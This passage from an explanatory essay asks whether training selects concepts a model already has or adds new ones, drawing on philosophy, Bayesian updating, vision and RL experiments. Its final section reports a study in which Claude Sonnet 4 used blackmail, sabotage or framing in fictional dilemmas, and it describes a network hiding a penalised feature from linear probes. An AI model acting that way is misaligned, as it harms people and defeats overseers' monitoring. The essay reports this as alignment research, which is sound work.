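Learning can move a hypothesis from the latent space to the explicit one, but Perfors argues that it can never enlarge the latent space, because any rule for adding hypotheses would already determine which ones could be added. Fodor's point is therefore "true but trivial". People are born able to represent carburettors in the same sense that a new typewriter is able to produce *The Tempest*.

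Deigan also describes how a learner could come to consider a hypothesis without already having its concepts. Suppose a child divides objects into magnets and everything else. Her mind makes random changes to this theory, and one of them adds a third group, things that magnets attract but that do not attract each other. The new theory predicts what she sees better, so she keeps it. She thought of the third group before confirming that it existed, but only by luck. That does not mean she already had the ability to think of it, just as drawing ball 58 from a bag of 10,000 does not mean someone had the ability to draw that ball.

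A neural network's latent space contains everything it could compute under some setting of its weights, and its current features are a tiny part of that. The Othello network shows the difference. It encodes each disc as "mine" (m = 1) or "theirs" (m = −1), and suppose that it also encodes whose turn it is (t = 1 for Black, −1 for White). No weighted sum of m and t gives the disc's colour. But for these values,

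m × t = |m + t| − 1

which is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A typical unit in a network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Two such units, one computing m + t and the other −(m + t), together produce |m + t|. A network with two spare units could therefore represent "black" after a small change to their weights.

Whether feedback can add this concept depends on which weights training can change. If training adjusts only the final layer, it can reweight m and t but cannot produce the colour. If it can also change the layer below, the network can learn to represent the colour, although a few corrections may not be enough. For a large network, the useful question is therefore usually whether an overseer's feedback will move the weights to a setting that represents her concept, rather than whether such a setting exists.

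### Making room for a new hypothesis

A learner that gains a hypothesis must also decide how much to believe it, and ordinary Bayesian updating can't determine this if the hypothesis was missing from the prior. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule under which the old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to "she likes height" and 0.4 to "she likes short paths", then gains the hypothesis "she avoids laptops" and assigns it 0.3. The old hypotheses share the remaining 0.7 in the same 3 to 2 ratio, so they fall to 0.42 and 0.28.

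The rule does not determine the 0.3, but a robot that has kept its records can reconsider them. In the earlier example, five upward pushes in ten trips left odds of 69 to 1 that the person liked height. Suppose the robot now learns to recognise laptops, and its recordings show that all five pushes came on the five trips over a laptop. If "avoids laptops" predicts each trip correctly with 95 percent probability, it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, compared with about 0.0004 for "likes height". If all three hypotheses start out equal, "avoids laptops" ends up at 99.9 percent, and the odds between the other two remain 69 to 1. A robot that had recorded only height and length could not make this comparison, because its records would not show which trips passed over a laptop.

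The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new concept can affect the old hypotheses unequally. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to "she is protecting something on the desk" and 0.4 to "she is moving the arm out of her way". It then acquires the concept of water damage, which gives her another possible reason to protect something but is not a rival to either hypothesis. The first hypothesis should therefore gain on the second, yet the rule keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. A defender can split the change into two steps, becoming aware of water damage and then learning how common it is, and apply the rule only to the first. This answers the objection, but the rule then provides less guidance on how beliefs should change in practice.

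### Choosing among features a network already has

Some of the clearest evidence for selection comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In most of the training pictures the background matches the bird, so a network trained in the usual way relies partly on the background. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only the network's last layer, using a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the bird. This removed most of the reliance on the background. A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the network must already have had features for the birds themselves.

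This repair needs pictures in which the bird and the background do not match. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed all such pictures, so the labels fitted "water bird" and "water background" equally well. An ordinary network then scored 51.6 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. They corrected it by specifying which of its own concepts to ignore.

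To find a direction in the network's activations that represents the background, they showed it 64 birds, each on both land and water, and subtracted the average activation for land from the average for water. They then added a penalty during training for any effect this direction had on the answer. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose to between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the version of the penalty.

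A simplified version shows what the penalty does. Let b be 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let g be the same for the background. The network computes

score = w₁b + w₂g

In training, b always equals g, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same scores. With a penalty of λw₂² added, the best weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where the penalty is zero.

The method works only if the network already has both concepts. If its average activations were the same for the two backgrounds, subtracting them would give zero, and there would be no direction to penalise. If it had no feature for the bird, setting w₂ to zero would leave it with no basis for classifying the bird. The direction must also be accurate, since the specification is "only as precise as the direction". In a version with most of the network frozen, directions from subtracted averages gave about 90 percent accuracy on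 the worst combination, while directions from a probe gave about 80 percent.

Fel and colleagues can also specify more complex rules, such as recognising a springer spaniel by its tongue when the tongue is visible and by its ears otherwise. They extracted every concept in that rule from the network. If the network lacks a concept that an overseer needs, such as fragility, she could still sort pictures into fragile and sturdy, but the subtraction would at best give her a direction for something that correlates with fragility in those pictures.

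### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Researchers have the same dispute about language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new abilities or brings out abilities already present in the *base model*, which is the model before this training.

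Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models by how many problems they solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem within 256. Training that raises p to 60 percent greatly improves its chance on a single attempt, but only raises its chance within 256 attempts from 92 percent to almost 100. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up when both had many.

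Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain in the models' output. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words), which was at about 4 percent of positions.

| Who wrote the answer | Problems solved in one attempt |
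|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A single opening word accounts for a third of the gain, which looks very much like selection. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent, so training had also made the model less likely to produce some of the base model's solutions.

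The trained model supplied 4 percent of the tokens in the mixed answers, which averaged 6,217 tokens, so it supplied about 250 per answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's top-ranked token at the same kind of position, after the same opening word, accuracy was only 14.7 percent. Most of the gain beyond the opening word therefore depended on which tokens the trained model chose, and 250 tokens could easily carry something the base model lacked.

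Rewards of this kind have a blind spot. In the training method that most of these studies use, the model learns from how each attempt compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by training models on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve, then returning to reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the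 base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

An overseer who only approves or rejects a model's behaviour is in much the same position. If a robot never handles a dull plaster figurine gently, the overseer cannot reward it for doing so. A demonstration can show the robot something it would not have tried.

Longer training may also take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving the individual steps that make up a solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about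 0.15 percent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 35 percent of the time in a single attempt. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether one looks at whole solutions or individual steps. It could be consistent with Fodor's original argument, which allowed learners to combine concepts they already have.

Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe the question as unsettled, but the disagreement has narrowed. Short training runs with right-or-wrong rewards mostly increase the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce, while longer runs and outside guidance can sometimes do more. These experiments measured whether models solved problems rather than which concepts they represented, so they are indirect evidence about what an overseer's feedback can do.

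### New words and a second pair of eyes

Giving a model a new word seems to be the most direct way to add a concept. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare Carey's placeholder words with how some image generators start with a fixed encoding of words and then learn to connect those words to pictures. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model. They trained only each new word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it, on examples of a property such as flattery or short answers, and left all the other weights unchanged. Using the word in a prompt then made the model's answers show that property.

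The new word is added to the model's vocabulary, but the model's response to it comes entirely from weights that did not change. In some cases, the model could describe the word's meaning in ordinary language, and putting that description in the prompt had a similar effect to using the word. This suggests that the word selected a behaviour the model could already produce. Such a word would be useful to an overseer who cannot find the right wording for her concept, but it is weak evidence that training gave the model a new concept.

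Vision provides a better case for addition. Many systems that answer questions about images pass the image through CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and give the result to a language model. Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP encoded almost identically but another encoder, DINOv2, encoded very differently. People could easily see the differences, such as which way an animal was facing, but the systems often answered questions about these pairs wrongly. Supplying DINOv2's features alongside CLIP's raised accuracy on the pairs by up to about 11 percentage points.

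The overseer can draw a distinction that the system handles badly, and the system improved when it was given a new source of information, DINOv2, rather than more feedback. If CLIP had given both photographs the same encoding, no correction to the language model could have separated them. But the pairs only needed a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two encodings point in the same direction. Two encodings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, so the language model might have learned to use the remaining difference. The gain shows that DINOv2 made the distinction easier to use, but not that CLIP had lost it.

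### How training builds an encoding

Fel and colleagues also provide evidence that ordinary training can build a new encoding, although they were studying a different problem. When they penalised a fixed direction for the background, the network sometimes started encoding the background in another direction, because using it still helped predict the labels.

They analysed this in a simple network that receives an unwanted feature x as one of its inputs. After they blocked the old encoding, a new one grew at a rate proportional to

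−(average of error × x)

where the error is the network's output minus the correct answer. The same formula indicates when feedback could help a network to develop a concept that an overseer wants. Suppose x is 1 for fragile things and −1 for sturdy ones, and the network currently judges fragility by shininess, answering 1 for shiny things and −1 for dull ones.

| Object | Fragile | Shiny | Network's answer | Correct answer | Error × fragile | Error × shiny |
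|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wooden block | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plaster figurine | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Steel pan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Feedback on thousands of wine glasses and wooden blocks would not change the network, because it makes no errors on them. Adding the figurine and the pan changes the averages to −1 for fragility and 1 for shininess, so training strengthens the use of fragility and weakens the use of shininess. If a network can already fit the feedback in some other way, training does not push it to build the concept. Varied examples matter because the network can no longer fit the feedback that way.

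Training under this pressure can produce complex encodings. In another small network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found and removed every direction from which a linear probe could read the feature. When they did this at least every ten steps, the network came to encode the feature only in combination with others. A linear probe could no longer detect it, but a nonlinear one read it almost perfectly. The network remained 80 percent accurate, whereas without the feature it could have reached at most about 65 percent.

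That result comes from a single run, and both small networks received the feature as a ready-made input. A robot would have to compute fragility from shapes, textures and perhaps memories of what broke, because its camera does not supply a number for it. Learning to do so would require many more changes to its weights.

### When the same behaviour has two explanations

The form of feedback can matter a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training it on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent,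 though the AI made the right choice in both sets.

An even more distant kind of training, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave advice, needed far less data. Three million tokens of advice brought the rate to about 1 percent, matching the result from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas with reasons. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader automated audit.

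One explanation is that the reasons singled out a concept Claude already had. Refusing to blackmail an engineer fits both a general principle about honesty and oversight and a narrow rule about scenes that look like the test. Explaining the refusal makes the narrow rule less plausible. The way the researchers produced the advice supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, then rewrote them with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, in its prompt. So the model that failed the dilemmas could already produce the right reasoning when prompted. Without the rewriting step, the rate after training was 19 percent.

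But a model that can apply a principle it has just read may not have a representation of it that it uses unprompted, and training could have built one. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, because its safety training had not covered such situations. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour. The training could have made an existing idea of a good AI more prominent or added detail that the idea lacked. The researchers say they do not have a complete account of the mechanism.

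Earlier training also affects what a model learns from the same feedback. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how they should behave before training them on demonstrations. Two models that received identical demonstrations could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. An overseer who saw only the demonstrations and how well the models copied them would not know which values each had learned.

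Good behaviour after training can therefore result from either selection or addition. To help tell them apart, researchers can keep a copy of the model from before training. If a probe finds the concept in that copy, and retraining only the last layer produces the same improvement on new cases, the feedback probably selected a concept the model already had. If the improvement requires changes to earlier layers, training may have added the concept. It may also have converted something the model already tracked into a form its last layer can use. For example, a network that tracks "mine" and "theirs" could learn to convert them into black and white.
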